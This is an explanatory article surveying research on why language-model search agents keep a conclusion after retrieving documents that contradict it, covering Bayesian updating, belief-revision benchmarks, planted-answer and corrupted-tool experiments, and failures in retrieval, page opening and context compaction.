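# Why Language-Model Agents Often Fail to Revise a Conclusion When Retrieved Documents Contradict It

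## What it means for an agent to keep a contradicted conclusion

A search agent is a language model that repeatedly writes search queries and opens documents, then answers a question. A recurring fault of these agents is to settle on a conclusion, retrieve a document that contradicts it, and still give the original conclusion as the answer.

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, give an office example. An employee asks an internal assistant to re-check a refund rule after a wrong first answer. The assistant may find the governing policy in its search results but not open it, open it but repeat the old answer, or keep searching until its budget runs out. In each case the employee gets no correction, but an engineer would have to repair a different part of the system.

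### The search loop

Most search agents follow a pattern from *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, in which the model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text in which the model works out what to do next, and it changes nothing outside the model. An action is a call to a tool such as a search engine, and an observation is what the tool returns. The program around the model adds all three to the context, the text that the model receives as input at its next step. The model's weights stay fixed during a run, so the context is its only record of what has happened.

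The original system had a simple interface to Wikipedia with three actions. One fetched the first five sentences of an article, another found the next sentence containing a given string, and the third ended the run with an answer. Current products use much the same loop with better tools. OpenAI's web search tool for developers lets a model search, open a page, or find text within a page, and OpenAI's reasoning models refine their searches as they read the results.

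In the set-up that Pagadala and colleagues used, a run starts with the question in the context, and the model writes a search query. The search engine returns five documents, each shown as a title and a 500-character preview. These documents have *surfaced*, but the model has seen only their titles and previews. It can then *open* any of them, which adds the page's text to the context, cut at 6,000 characters. After at most 20 rounds, the program removes the tools and prompts the model for an answer.

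Agent designs (the prompts, tools, memory and stopping rule around the model) differ in how they handle the growing history. The simplest keep every observation, in what *CORE* (2026) describes as an append-only context. *IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most open-source search agents still work this way, and argues that early errors become embedded in the run. More than 59% of its ReAct runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, also filled a 64,000-token context before reaching an answer. *IterSynth*'s own design instead keeps a running summary, and the model plans its next search from only the question and that summary. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), even an opened page reaches the agent as a summary written to fit its query. Summaries save space, but if one omits a contradiction, the agent loses it for the rest of the run unless it happens to find it again.

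### Trained-in knowledge and multi-hop questions

A model can answer many questions without searching, using what it learned in training, which is its trained-in knowledge. Researchers usually measure this knowledge by asking for a closed-book answer, one given without documents or search. The term "closed-book" goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), an experiment in which a model received only the question and had to answer from its parameters.

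Search agents mostly face questions that need more than one fact. In a multi-hop question, the agent needs one fact to know what to look up next. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", where the agent has to find Sam Nujoma before it can look for his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba. The paper also explains that such questions are hard because a model that gets each hop right with independent probability *p*, and cannot skip any, gets through *k* hops with probability at most *p*<sup>k</sup>. A model that is right 90% of the time on single hops would get through two hops at most 81% of the time and four hops at most about 66% of the time.

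In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) describe a run that shows how much depends on an agent's early retrieval steps. The agent had to name the party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. It first retrieved a passage that identified the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention a party. That passage is useless to a fresh reader given only the passage and the question, but the agent used the name in its next query, which found the party. When they deleted documents one at a time and replayed the runs, they found that between 27% and 36% of what the agent had read was useless alone but helpful to the run, depending on how they scored usefulness alone.

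An agent will put a wrong name from the first hop into its second query as easily as a right one, and the search engine then returns accurate pages about the wrong person.

### A run that goes wrong

Suppose a user asks which town the designer of Tarrowby Bridge came from. The bridge and everyone connected with it are invented. Answering takes two hops, first identifying the designer and then finding the town. A run might go as follows.

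1. The model's first thought is that Edith Vale designed the bridge. This comes from trained-in knowledge and is wrong, and the model does not look it up.
2. It searches for Vale's home town, opens a biography and finds Aldmoor. The biography is accurate.
3. It writes a note: Vale designed the bridge and came from Aldmoor. Only the second half has a source, but the wording gives no hint of that.
4. It searches once more, this time for the bridge, and opens a county history. The historian credits the design to Thomas Reeve, a native of Kelsmere, and mentions Vale as the engineer who repaired the bridge thirty years later.
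5. The model writes that the history confirms Vale's connection with the bridge, and answers Aldmoor.

Aldmoor is the *prior answer*, the conclusion the agent already holds when it retrieves the county history. The lines about Reeve are a *decisive passage*, a passage that is enough to show the correct answer.

The agent went wrong at step 5, where it kept the unsupported claim even though the refutation was also in its context. Relying on memory for the first hop was not itself a mistake. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for search agents, gives extra credit to an agent that reaches the right answer by filling a gap in its search with knowledge from training. The final answer alone doesn't show that the failure happened at step 5, because the user would have received the same answer if the agent had stopped at step 3, or had seen the county history in its results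 and never opened it.

### When an agent ought to revise

Many documents are wrong, so a contradiction is not always a reason to change an answer. The usual standard for when to change it comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the belief a reasoner should hold after new evidence, given its earlier belief. Here, "belief" means the probability that a model gives when asked, as in *BASIL* (2025).

Call Aldmoor A and Kelsmere B, and assume for now that one of them must be correct. The agent gives A a probability *p*. It then reads a source in favour of B, and sources of this kind are right with probability *r*, whichever town is the true one. The new belief in A should be

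$$P(A \mid \text{source for } B) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)\,r}$$

The top of the fraction is the chance that A is true and the source is mistaken. The bottom adds the chance that B is true and the source is right. For an agent that starts out 80% sure of A, the numbers come out like this:

| What the agent reads in favour of B | Weight of A against B | Belief in A | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
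| Nothing | 0.80 : 0.20 | 80% | A |
| One source, right 90% of the time | 0.08 : 0.18 | 31% | B |
| One source, right 70% of the time | 0.24 : 0.14 | 63% | A |
| Two independent sources, each right 70% of the time | 0.072 : 0.098 | 42% | B |
| One source, right 70% of the time, and a copy of it | 0.24 : 0.14 | 63% | A |

With two candidates and one source, the agent should switch exactly when the source's reliability, *r*, is greater than the agent's prior confidence, *p*.

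The last two rows differ because two independent sources mislead the agent only if both make the mistake, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. A copy repeats its original whether the original is right or wrong, so finding it gives the agent no new evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, work out the cases in between, using reports that are each right 65% of the time but partly share their errors. With a correlation of 0.3 between the correctness of two reports from one source, a second agreeing report is worth about half as much as an independent one, and a third report is worth less than a fifth as much.

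Copies are common enough for this to matter. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a near-duplicate detector over 200,000 English news articles and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. This figure is a lower bound because their sample left out many of the matching copies.

Real questions also have more than two possible answers. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the general form of the rule, that a source counts for more when its answer would have been an unlikely mistake. Suppose the 70% source, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of ten towns, and it names Kelsmere, the only alternative the agent had considered. If the correct answer were Aldmoor, the source would have had only a 3% chance of naming Kelsmere. Belief in Aldmoor should then fall from 80% to about 15%, compared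 with 63% in the two-candidate calculation.

Good models can do this arithmetic. When Shao and colleagues told the models how reliable the reports were and how they depended on each other, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. GPT-6 Luna, which they ran without reasoning, stayed close to its starting point, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) similarly found that models broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, while modern reasoning models could follow it exactly over ten or more pieces of evidence.

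A search agent has a harder task because it isn't given *r*. It has to judge how far to trust a county history and whether two web pages go back to one source. It also needs a sensible *p*. If an agent is 99% sure of a guess and a source that is right 90% of the time contradicts it, applying Bayes' rule correctly lowers the agent's belief only to 92%. An agent may therefore keep a contradicted answer because it handled the new evidence badly or because it was far too confident beforehand.

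### Failing to revise, holding firm and revising wrongly

An agent *fails to revise* when it keeps a wrong answer despite having evidence strong enough to overturn it. It *holds firm* when it keeps its answer and is right to, because the contradicting source is weak. The two look identical from outside, so counting unchanged answers doesn't measure how often agents fail to revise. An agent can also make the opposite error and give up a correct answer for a false one.

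Kawada and Kellis deal with this by separately measuring how often a model adopts a correct answer that someone proposes and how often it adopts an incorrect one. A model that accepts every proposed answer does perfectly on the first measure and terribly on the second, and a model that never changes its answer does the reverse.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, turn the same concern into three norms. A model should change its answer more when the source is reliable, and more when the new claim is nearer the truth than its own answer was. If its answer was already correct, it should not change it at all. They tested this by asking models for a number, telling them that a named news outlet had given a different one, and asking again. Thirteen models, the newest of them GPT-5, performed near chance on the first two norms. Failing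 the norm about truth is easier to excuse than failing the norm about sources, because the truth norm is stricter than Bayes' rule: a model with no knowledge of the subject cannot tell whether the new claim is nearer the truth.

Scoring by final answers can also count sound reasoning as a failure to revise. An agent that is 80% sure of Aldmoor and reads one 70% reliable source for Kelsmere should keep Aldmoor, but if its 80% was well founded, it will still be wrong 37% of the time. A scorer who sees only those wrong answers would record them as failures to revise. Researchers can largely avoid this by supplying decisive passages, which push *r* close to 1, and by starting the agent from an answer they know to be false. Some agents also respond to a contradiction by abstaining, which means replying that the question cannot be answered. They drop the old conclusion without adopting the new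 one, which may be reasonable when the probabilities are 42% and 58%.

### Five explanations

For the cases that really are failures to revise, researchers have offered five explanations:

1. The contradicting evidence never reaches the model, because the search misses the document, the agent leaves it unopened, or the decisive passage lies outside the part that enters the context.
2. The agent is anchored, giving its early answers and early search results more weight than their reliability warrants.
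3. What the model learned in training outweighs the documents it retrieves.
4. The agent finds sources that disagree with one another and cannot work out which of them to believe.
5. The agent answers too soon, before it has checked its conclusion against the evidence it has or could still find.

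## How researchers test whether agents revise

A wrong final answer is equally consistent with all five explanations. To tell them apart, researchers usually compare runs that differ in one respect, such as whether the agent began with a wrong answer or which documents it received.

### The question sets

Most of these experiments borrow their questions from existing benchmarks. HotpotQA, from 2018, has about 113,000 questions, most of which require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and marked the sentences that support each answer. MuSiQue, which also draws on Wikipedia, has questions that require two to four reasoning steps, or hops. Language models have seen Wikipedia in training, so an agent can answer many of the questions in both benchmarks correctly without learning anything from its search.

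BrowseComp-Plus pairs 830 hard questions from BrowseComp with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, human labels identify the evidence documents and, among them, the "gold" documents that contain the answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined the 366 questions for which some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. The agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Because the collection is fixed, researchers can also repeat an experiment on the same documents, which they can't do on the live web.

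### Planting a wrong answer

Pagadala and colleagues wanted wrong answers that each model was likely to believe, so they asked it every BrowseComp-Plus question closed-book and collected its incorrect answers. They then put each one back into the conversation, either as an earlier reply from the assistant or as a claim by the user. After that, the model either received a fixed set of passages or searched for itself.

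The main comparison gives the model the same passages with and without the planted answer earlier in the conversation. The planted answer originally came from the model's trained-in knowledge, so without this control a repeated answer would be hard to interpret, since the model might have produced it again anyway. If the model answers correctly from the passages alone but wrongly when the planted answer precedes them, the conversation is the likely cause. Another condition uses passages of similar length on the same topic that contain neither the correct answer nor the planted one, to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of more text.

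Each model gets a different test because each makes different mistakes. One model had 285 usable questions and another had 542. The ranking of the models stayed the same on the 122 questions they shared, though the planted answers still differed by model. Agents may also treat a planted answer differently from one they reached themselves, because a planted answer comes without the evidence that led to it. In the Tarrowby Bridge run, the agent based its belief in Aldmoor on an accurate biography, which a planted "The answer is Aldmoor" would lack.

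Results also depend on how experimenters present the planted answer. In Pagadala and colleagues' most forceful version, the user claims to be certain and asks for confirmation, which changes the speaker, the wording and the request together. A model that then abstains may be reacting to pressure or only reporting that it cannot confirm the claim. In their search runs, they separated speaker from wording. With different wordings, agents adopted a user's wrong answer 7 points more often than an assistant's. With identical wording, the average difference was zero, because one model adopted the user's version 7 points more often and the other 7 points less often.

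### Replacing one tool result

An agent can also pick up its error from a document. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* starts from recorded HotpotQA runs that ended in the correct answer. The experimenters replace one tool result that the answer depended on, for instance with a fluent but false passage, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. The original success shows the agent could answer the question, and the unaltered tools give it a chance to discover the error. However, starting only from successes leaves out the harder questions, where the agent might find it more difficult to recover from a false lead.

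An agent can recover in this test without noticing an error. *When Tools Lie* (2026) corrupted the tools of agents that solve mathematical problems. In 11 of one group of 55 trials, the agent just repeated the same call and received the true value, because the corruption did not last. An agent can also work out the right value without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong, so counting only the errors that agents mention underestimates how often they correct them.

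### Withdrawing or reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether an agent's answer depends on the evidence. Their agents answered multiple-choice biology questions from files that record gene activity in individual cells. Each question came with several versions of its files. One version had only harmless changes, such as shuffled rows, and an agent that follows its data should keep its answer. Another lacked the evidence for the correct answer, so the agent should change its answer or say that the data are insufficient. In a third, the data pointed to a different option, and the agent should switch to it.

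They also prove that a single run cannot show whether an agent would revise its conclusion. Two agents could take exactly the same steps and give the same answer on the original files, yet only one might change its answer on the reversed files. Even a careful reader could not tell them apart from the first run alone.

Agents built on Claude models answered 95% of the 18 questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Only 41% of their runs gave the correct answer, reacted when the evidence was removed, and also switched when it was reversed. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene it needed, PECAM1, was missing from the file, and chose it anyway as "the only option left". That answer could have come from memory or from eliminating the alternatives. The reversed files help distinguish the two, because an agent that relies on elimination should switch its answer, while one that relies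 on memory should not.

Reversed files are false, so an agent that knows which gene marks a cell type may be right to keep its original answer. Zhang and Li looked for signs of such reasoning and found few. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents followed the reversal in 61% of runs overall, and in only 67% when the altered data looked biologically ordinary. Justified distrust therefore probably does not explain most of the failures, though an agent's written reasoning may leave out what decided its answer.

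The same objection applies whenever experimenters use false documents as evidence about the real world. Pagadala and colleagues avoid the problem by planting a false answer and contradicting it with genuine documents.

### Building fictional document collections

Researchers can also invent the subject, so that the agent starts with no relevant knowledge. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used a program to generate 1,000 small worlds of fictional people, organisations and events. One question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Of the 20 documents in its collection, three name the correct director, two name somebody else, and the rest are irrelevant.

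The program records each document's role when it writes the document, so the researchers can check, without asking anyone to interpret the text, whether the agent's searches returned the contradicting evidence and whether the agent opened it. They can also change one detail, such as the order of two search results or a guess that the user offers, and keep everything else the same.

These worlds are much simpler than the web. The typical document is under 20 words long, and its nine-word preview often reveals the name, so an agent may see the contradiction without opening anything. The limit on tool calls can also make the scoring questionable. In one run of the symposium test, which allowed three calls, the agent searched once, opened one document for each candidate, and reported that the sources disagreed. The answer key is based on three documents supporting one candidate and two supporting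 the other, but the agent had read only one for each, so abstaining was reasonable. Xiao and Yu record such cases separately. Their measure of adoption is rougher, because it counts any incorrect answer that contains the wrong candidate's full name, even if the agent only mentions it.

### Labelling the steps of full runs

All these designs interfere with the agent, so they cannot show how often it ignores evidence in ordinary work. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied the full records of scientific agents at work. A language model labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, then linked steps that depended on one another. The researchers could then count patterns, such as evidence that no later step uses.

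A link missing from the record is weaker evidence of a fault than a changed answer in a controlled comparison, because the agent may have used a result without writing that it did, or the result may have agreed with what it already believed, so no change was needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, also produced the labels.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) gives seven models the same real records of 43 scientific investigations by agents, each cut off just before the diagnosis. In the easiest version, a model interprets a single experiment. The next version adds a working hypothesis that the model must defend or update, and the hardest versions show the whole log with progressively less help. If a model interprets the experiment correctly but fails once it has a hypothesis to defend, its trouble is with revising rather than with understanding the result.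 Claude Opus 4.6 produced 42 of the 43 records, so most of the models were judging investigations they had not conducted.

### Sorting and counting the outcomes

A run with a planted wrong answer can end in five ways:

- **Correct:** the agent gives the right answer.
- **Adoption:** it repeats the planted answer.
- **Other wrong answer:** it commits to a different false answer.
- **Abstention:** it says that it cannot answer the question.
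- **No usable answer:** it returns nothing, reaches a limit before answering, or writes something from which the scorer cannot extract an answer.

To measure the harm that a planted answer does, researchers run each question with and without it. A *loss* is a question that the agent gets right without the planted answer but not with it, and a *gain* is the reverse. The paired accuracy change is

$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{gains} - \text{losses}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

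The formula has to include gains because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right. If researchers ran it twice on 200 questions and changed nothing, about 32 answers would go from right to wrong and about 32 from wrong to right. Counting only the losses would suggest that accuracy had fallen by 16 percentage points when it had stayed about the same.

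Now suppose that a planted answer causes an agent to lose 30 correct answers and gain 6, out of 200 questions. The change is (6 − 30) / 200, or −12 points. The 30 losses consist of 18 adoptions, 8 abstentions and 4 missing answers. If no other run ended in an abstention or a missing answer, the result depends on the scorer's choices as follows:

| Pairs that the scorer keeps | Losses | Gains | Pairs | Change in points |
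|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 6 | 200 | −12.0 |
| All except missing answers | 26 | 6 | 196 | −10.2 |
| All except abstentions | 22 | 6 | 192 | −8.3 |
| All except both | 18 | 6 | 188 | −6.4 |

Dropping abstentions and missing answers nearly halves the apparent harm and can also reverse a comparison. A second agent might lose 22 answers, all to adoption, and gain 6. Its change over all pairs is −8 points, which is better than the first agent's. After the scorer drops abstentions and missing answers, the first agent seems better, at −6.4 points against −8.

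Of the agent's 30 losses, 12 happened in some way other than adoption. The bottom row leaves these out, so it also makes sticking to the planted answer look like the agent's only fault. Calling all 30 losses failures to revise would be the opposite mistake, because it would include those 12.

Researchers usually have another language model sort the responses, which can introduce errors. The two judge models that Pagadala and colleagues used agreed on 94.4% of the labels they both gave, but they could share the same mistakes, and no human independently checked the labels. Simple text matching can produce larger errors. In a side test with a small model, the planted answer seemed to reduce the number of correct responses from 154 out of 400 to zero. When the researchers read the responses, they found that every one their program had marked wrong contained the correct answer, followed by a source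 marker that the prompt had asked for. After they deleted the markers, the program marked all 800 responses in the two conditions correct.

A judge can also give higher scores to agents that ignore the evidence. Zhang and Li gave their judges the original answer key, as an ordinary benchmark would. Between a run that followed the reversed data and one that ignored it, a Claude judge scored the first higher only about 12% of the time, counting ties as half. Asking the judges to grade whether the answer was grounded in the data raised this to over 70%.

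Many experiments also take only one sample for each question and condition. When Pagadala and colleagues ran the same agent twice with no change, its accuracy was 29% and then 25%, so differences of a few points between single runs mean little. The −12 points in the invented example would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −18 to −6. Single samples are especially misleading when researchers keep only the questions the agent first got right, because the 80% model above would fail a fifth of those on a rerun anyway. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reduces the problem by running its main tests three times with the same corruption targets.

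### Testing belief revision without retrieval

Some tests skip the search and give the model new information directly, so a failure to revise cannot result from a bad search engine or an unopened page.

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test, a dataset called Belief-R. In one example, the model first reads two premises, that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. Then it reads a third premise. If this is "she will study late if the library stays open", the model should treat its conclusion as uncertain, because the library might close. If it is "she will study late if she has textbooks to read", the model should keep its conclusion, because the textbooks are only another reason to study. The overall score averages accuracy on the cases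 that call for an update and accuracy on those that do not.

The best of about 30 models scored around 50%, which a model could also get by never changing its answer. Models that did well on one half of the test tended to do badly on the other. The test included no models newer than GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The answer key is also debatable. Models had to say what "necessarily" follows, and in standard logic an extra premise never cancels a valid conclusion, so the woman will study late in both cases. The key reflects how most human annotators read the sentences, so a model could lose points for being strictly logical.

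*AGM-Bench* takes its standard from a formal theory of rational belief change. The theory, called AGM after its creators Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, dates from a 1985 paper and still forms the core of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*. It consists of postulates, or rules that a rational reasoner should obey. Suppose a reasoner believes that Edith Vale designed Tarrowby Bridge and that Vale came from Aldmoor, and then learns that Thomas Reeve was the sole designer. The six basic rules in the benchmark amount to this:

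| Postulate | What a rational reasoner does |
|---|---|
| Success | Believes that Reeve designed the bridge |
| Consistency | Stops believing that Vale designed it |
| Preservation | Still believes that Vale came from Aldmoor |
| Vacuity | On learning that the bridge has three arches, which contradicts nothing, gives up no beliefs |
| Inclusion | Adds the three arches and whatever follows from them and its other beliefs, but nothing more |
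| Extensionality | Ends up with the same beliefs if the same news comes in different words |

Further rules cover several revisions in a row. Across 2,400 artificial scenarios, the seven models usually obeyed Success and Consistency but often broke Inclusion and Preservation. After repeated revisions, they tended to keep retracted information and drop beliefs that the new information did not affect. The models with reasoning training, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were better at a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.

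The theory assumes that new information should be believed. Camargo (2026) says in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that a real case of revision counts as irrational if it breaks a postulate. By that standard, an agent that rightly rejects an unreliable web page would be irrational, because it violates the Success postulate. *AGM-Bench* can therefore test whether a model revises its beliefs properly after accepting a correction, but not whether it accepts the right corrections.

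Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, generate conversations in which facts arrive one at a time and a program works out the correct answer after each. The things in them have made-up names, so memory is no help. Some conversations test *default reasoning*, in which general rules hold until an exception appears and more reliable sources override less reliable ones. Others test *inheritance*, in which a category passes a property to its subcategories unless something blocks it. The *anchoring rate* covers the conversations in which new facts changed the correct answer, and gives the share in which the model stayed with its first answer:

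| Model | Default reasoning | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 48% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 40% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 34% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 12% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5% | 5% |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 3% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 0% |

The two Qwen rows show results for the same model. Letting it reason before answering reduced its anchoring on default reasoning from 48% to 3%. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering. All of these models are now well behind the strongest ones, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the rates.

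A model with a low anchoring rate can still revise badly. Llama-3.1-8B has a fairly low rate on default reasoning, but in one inheritance test it wrongly changed its answer after 36% of irrelevant updates. GPT-5-mini almost never kept its first answer throughout a default-reasoning conversation, but it often answered wrongly when a fact defeated the conclusion it had just accepted. It recognised 95% of these facts as weakening the conclusion but gave the correct new answer only 20% of the time.

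The order of the questions also affects the results. Sadhu and colleagues normally asked for the model's conclusion first and then whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened it. In that order, Gemma-4-MoE handled supporting and contradicting facts about equally well on default reasoning. When they reversed the questions, it was 26 points more accurate on the supporting facts than on the contradicting ones.

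## First explanation: the contradicting evidence never reaches the model

An agent can revise its answer only in response to evidence it has read. According to the first explanation, most agents that seem stubborn never read the evidence that contradicts their conclusions. Either the search engine did not return the page containing it, the agent did not open the page, or the program around the model cut off the relevant part. If this is right, training models to be more open to correction would achieve little, and engineers should work on search and page handling instead.

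### The stages between a search and a corrected answer

An agent that holds a wrong answer has to get through five stages to correct it. In the invented Tarrowby Bridge run, the agent believed that Edith Vale had designed the bridge and answered Aldmoor, while a county history credited Thomas Reeve of Kelsmere. The run could have failed at any stage:

| Stage | How the run fails there | What an engineer would look at |
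|---|---|---|
| Surfaced | No query brings up the county history | Queries, index, ranking |
| Opened | The history is in the results, but the agent opens something else | Titles and previews, how the agent picks pages |
| Kept | The agent opens the history, but the program cuts the page before the lines about Reeve | Length limits, summaries |
| Used | The lines about Reeve are in the context, and the model still answers Aldmoor | The model, the prompt |
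| Answered | The agent keeps searching until its budget runs out | The stopping rule |

The first explanation puts most failures in the first three rows.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-Slice*, write an agent's accuracy as the probability that it retrieves the evidence times the probability that it uses the evidence once retrieved. The same idea extends to all five stages:

$$P(\text{corrected}) = P(\text{surfaced}) \times P(\text{opened} \mid \text{surfaced}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{opened}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{kept}) \times P(\text{answered} \mid \text{used})$$

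Each factor is the success rate among runs that got through the earlier stages. An agent that passes every stage 85% of the time corrects itself in 44% of runs. Improving an early stage raises final accuracy by a smaller amount, because some of the additional runs fail at later stages. Suppose better search returns the right page in 60% of runs instead of 50%. If the agent opens that page half the time it is returned, and gets the right answer 80% of the time it opens it, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points.

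The formula leaves out agents that get the answer from a preview, another page or memory. Such cases are rare on BrowseComp-Plus, since agents whose searches returned no document containing the answer almost never answered correctly.

### Pages that the search never finds

On hard questions, agents most often fail without ever retrieving the evidence they need. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus. For five of them, 52% to 64% of failed runs never retrieved a gold document. On the live web, a language model judged that the agent had not gathered enough facts in 68% to 88% of failed runs.

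All six agents used the same search engine, yet the weakest found 52% of the gold documents on average and the strongest 79%. The difference must come from their queries, so the search engine was not the main reason agents missed documents. In more than half of the runs that missed the gold documents, the agent found none of the supporting documents either. It was searching in the wrong place altogether, as would happen if a wrong hypothesis guided its queries. Failed runs were about two to three times as long as successful ones, but an agent that had not found a gold document in its first 25 searches rarely found one later.

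These figures cover all kinds of failures, including runs in which the agent had no earlier conclusion to revise. Pagadala and colleagues tested revision more directly. They ran two mid-sized open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, as search agents on 100 questions. Before the agent searched, they inserted an assistant turn that gave a wrong answer as a best guess.

Planting a wrong answer raised the number of questions on which Qwen3.5 gave that answer from 2 to 10, and raised Nemotron's number from 3 to 21. The gold page, which would have corrected the answer, never appeared in the search results in Nemotron's 21 runs. It appeared in eight of Qwen3.5's 10 runs, but the agent opened it in only three. So in 28 of the 31 runs where an agent repeated the planted answer, it had not opened the gold page. Some of these agents may have seen the evidence in a preview or on another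 page, but most of what looks like stubbornness in these runs could be agents failing to find a better answer.

The planted answer did not noticeably keep the agents from finding the evidence. Qwen3.5 retrieved 51% of the gold documents with the planted answer and 50% without it, while Nemotron retrieved 31% with it and 25% without it. The pages Qwen3.5 retrieved with the planted answer differed from those of an ordinary run no more than two ordinary runs differed from each other.

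Longer lists of search results should help if the problem is missing pages. Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results per search from five to 20 and left the planted answer in place. The agents surfaced 8.6 percentage points more of the gold documents, but the share of runs in which they opened a gold page changed by −1.0 point (95% confidence interval −7.0 to 5.0), and accuracy changed by 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0).

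The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit from better retrieval. With five results per search, the agents opened gold pages roughly half as often as their searches returned them. At that rate, retrieving gold pages 8.6 points more often would raise the share opened by about 4 points and accuracy by perhaps 3, and both intervals include gains of that size. The two agents also reacted differently to the longer lists. Nemotron repeated the planted answer 12 points less often, as one would expect if it had been missing the page, while Qwen3.5 repeated it 7 points more often.

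### Pages that the agent does not open

In a separate experiment on 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, Pagadala and colleagues removed the problem of finding the page. They put a gold page at the top of the agent's first search results, with its usual title and preview, and left the agent to decide whether to open it. The table gives the percentage of runs:

| Agent | Planted answer | Unaided: gold page surfaced | Unaided: decisive source opened | Gold page placed first: decisive source opened |
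|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | No | 44% | 24% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 | Yes | 44% | 32% | 36% |
| Nemotron | No | 42% | 19% | 38% |
| Nemotron | Yes | 31% | 8% | 46% |

Even when the page was ranked first, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 (interval 6 to 38) and by 10 points for Nemotron (interval −4 to 25).

The agents left the page unopened about as often without a planted answer as with one, which suggests that they didn't ignore it because they already had an answer. The planted answer made them less likely to open the page in only two of the four comparisons in the table, and in a sample this small, a single question changes the rate by about 4 points.

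A likelier reason is that a title and a preview often don't show that the page is relevant. In a multi-hop question, the page with the answer may share few words with the question, and an agent on its first search doesn't yet know the name that would identify the page. In an example from *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the correct answer was the mosque Taj-ul-Masajid. The search results contained three of the four gold pages, but the agent passed over them, twice read sections of a page listing the world's largest mosques, and answered Faisal Mosque.

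Wang and colleagues also tested how much the previews matter. Their agent sees each result as a card with the page's title, its section headings, and an extract of up to 25 words that the program picks to match the query. When they removed the extract and changed nothing else, accuracy fell by 2.9 points on HotpotQA, 4.3 on MuSiQue, and 6.8 on BrowseComp-Plus, even though the agents made more calls to the model.

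Wang and colleagues also tried giving the agent the full text of every result instead of letting it choose what to open, and it did much worse. On BrowseComp-Plus, it answered 13.6% of the questions correctly and surfaced a gold page on only 20% of them, compared with 34.7% and 53% for an agent that could choose. The agent given everything took in an average of 142,000 tokens per question, more than the model's context could hold at once, so it probably ran out of room before it reached the right page.

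(Some agents answer without opening any page at all. They have stopped too early rather than chosen badly, which is the subject of the fifth explanation.)

### Passages that the program cuts

An agent can open the right page and still miss the contradicting evidence, because the program may pass on only part of the page. In Pagadala and colleagues' search runs, the agent received the first 6,000 characters of a page, or about 1,000 words. If the decisive lines came later, the agent would not see them, but anyone who checked only whether it had opened the page would conclude that it had ignored the evidence.

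The program can also remove evidence after the agent has read it. When a run becomes too long, many agent designs compact it by having a model replace the history with a shorter version. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) describes a run whose history contained a lead called "Seeker 1". Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, each compacted this history, and the agent continued from each version with three actions left. Every time, the agent began a fresh search for a magazine article instead of following up the lead.

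Compaction can also turn a doubt into a settled fact. In another of the benchmark's cases, the agent had found an article that matched one clue but had eight authors instead of the required seven, and had moved on. Eight of the compacted histories left the article open, but three listed it as ruled out and included directions to search elsewhere.

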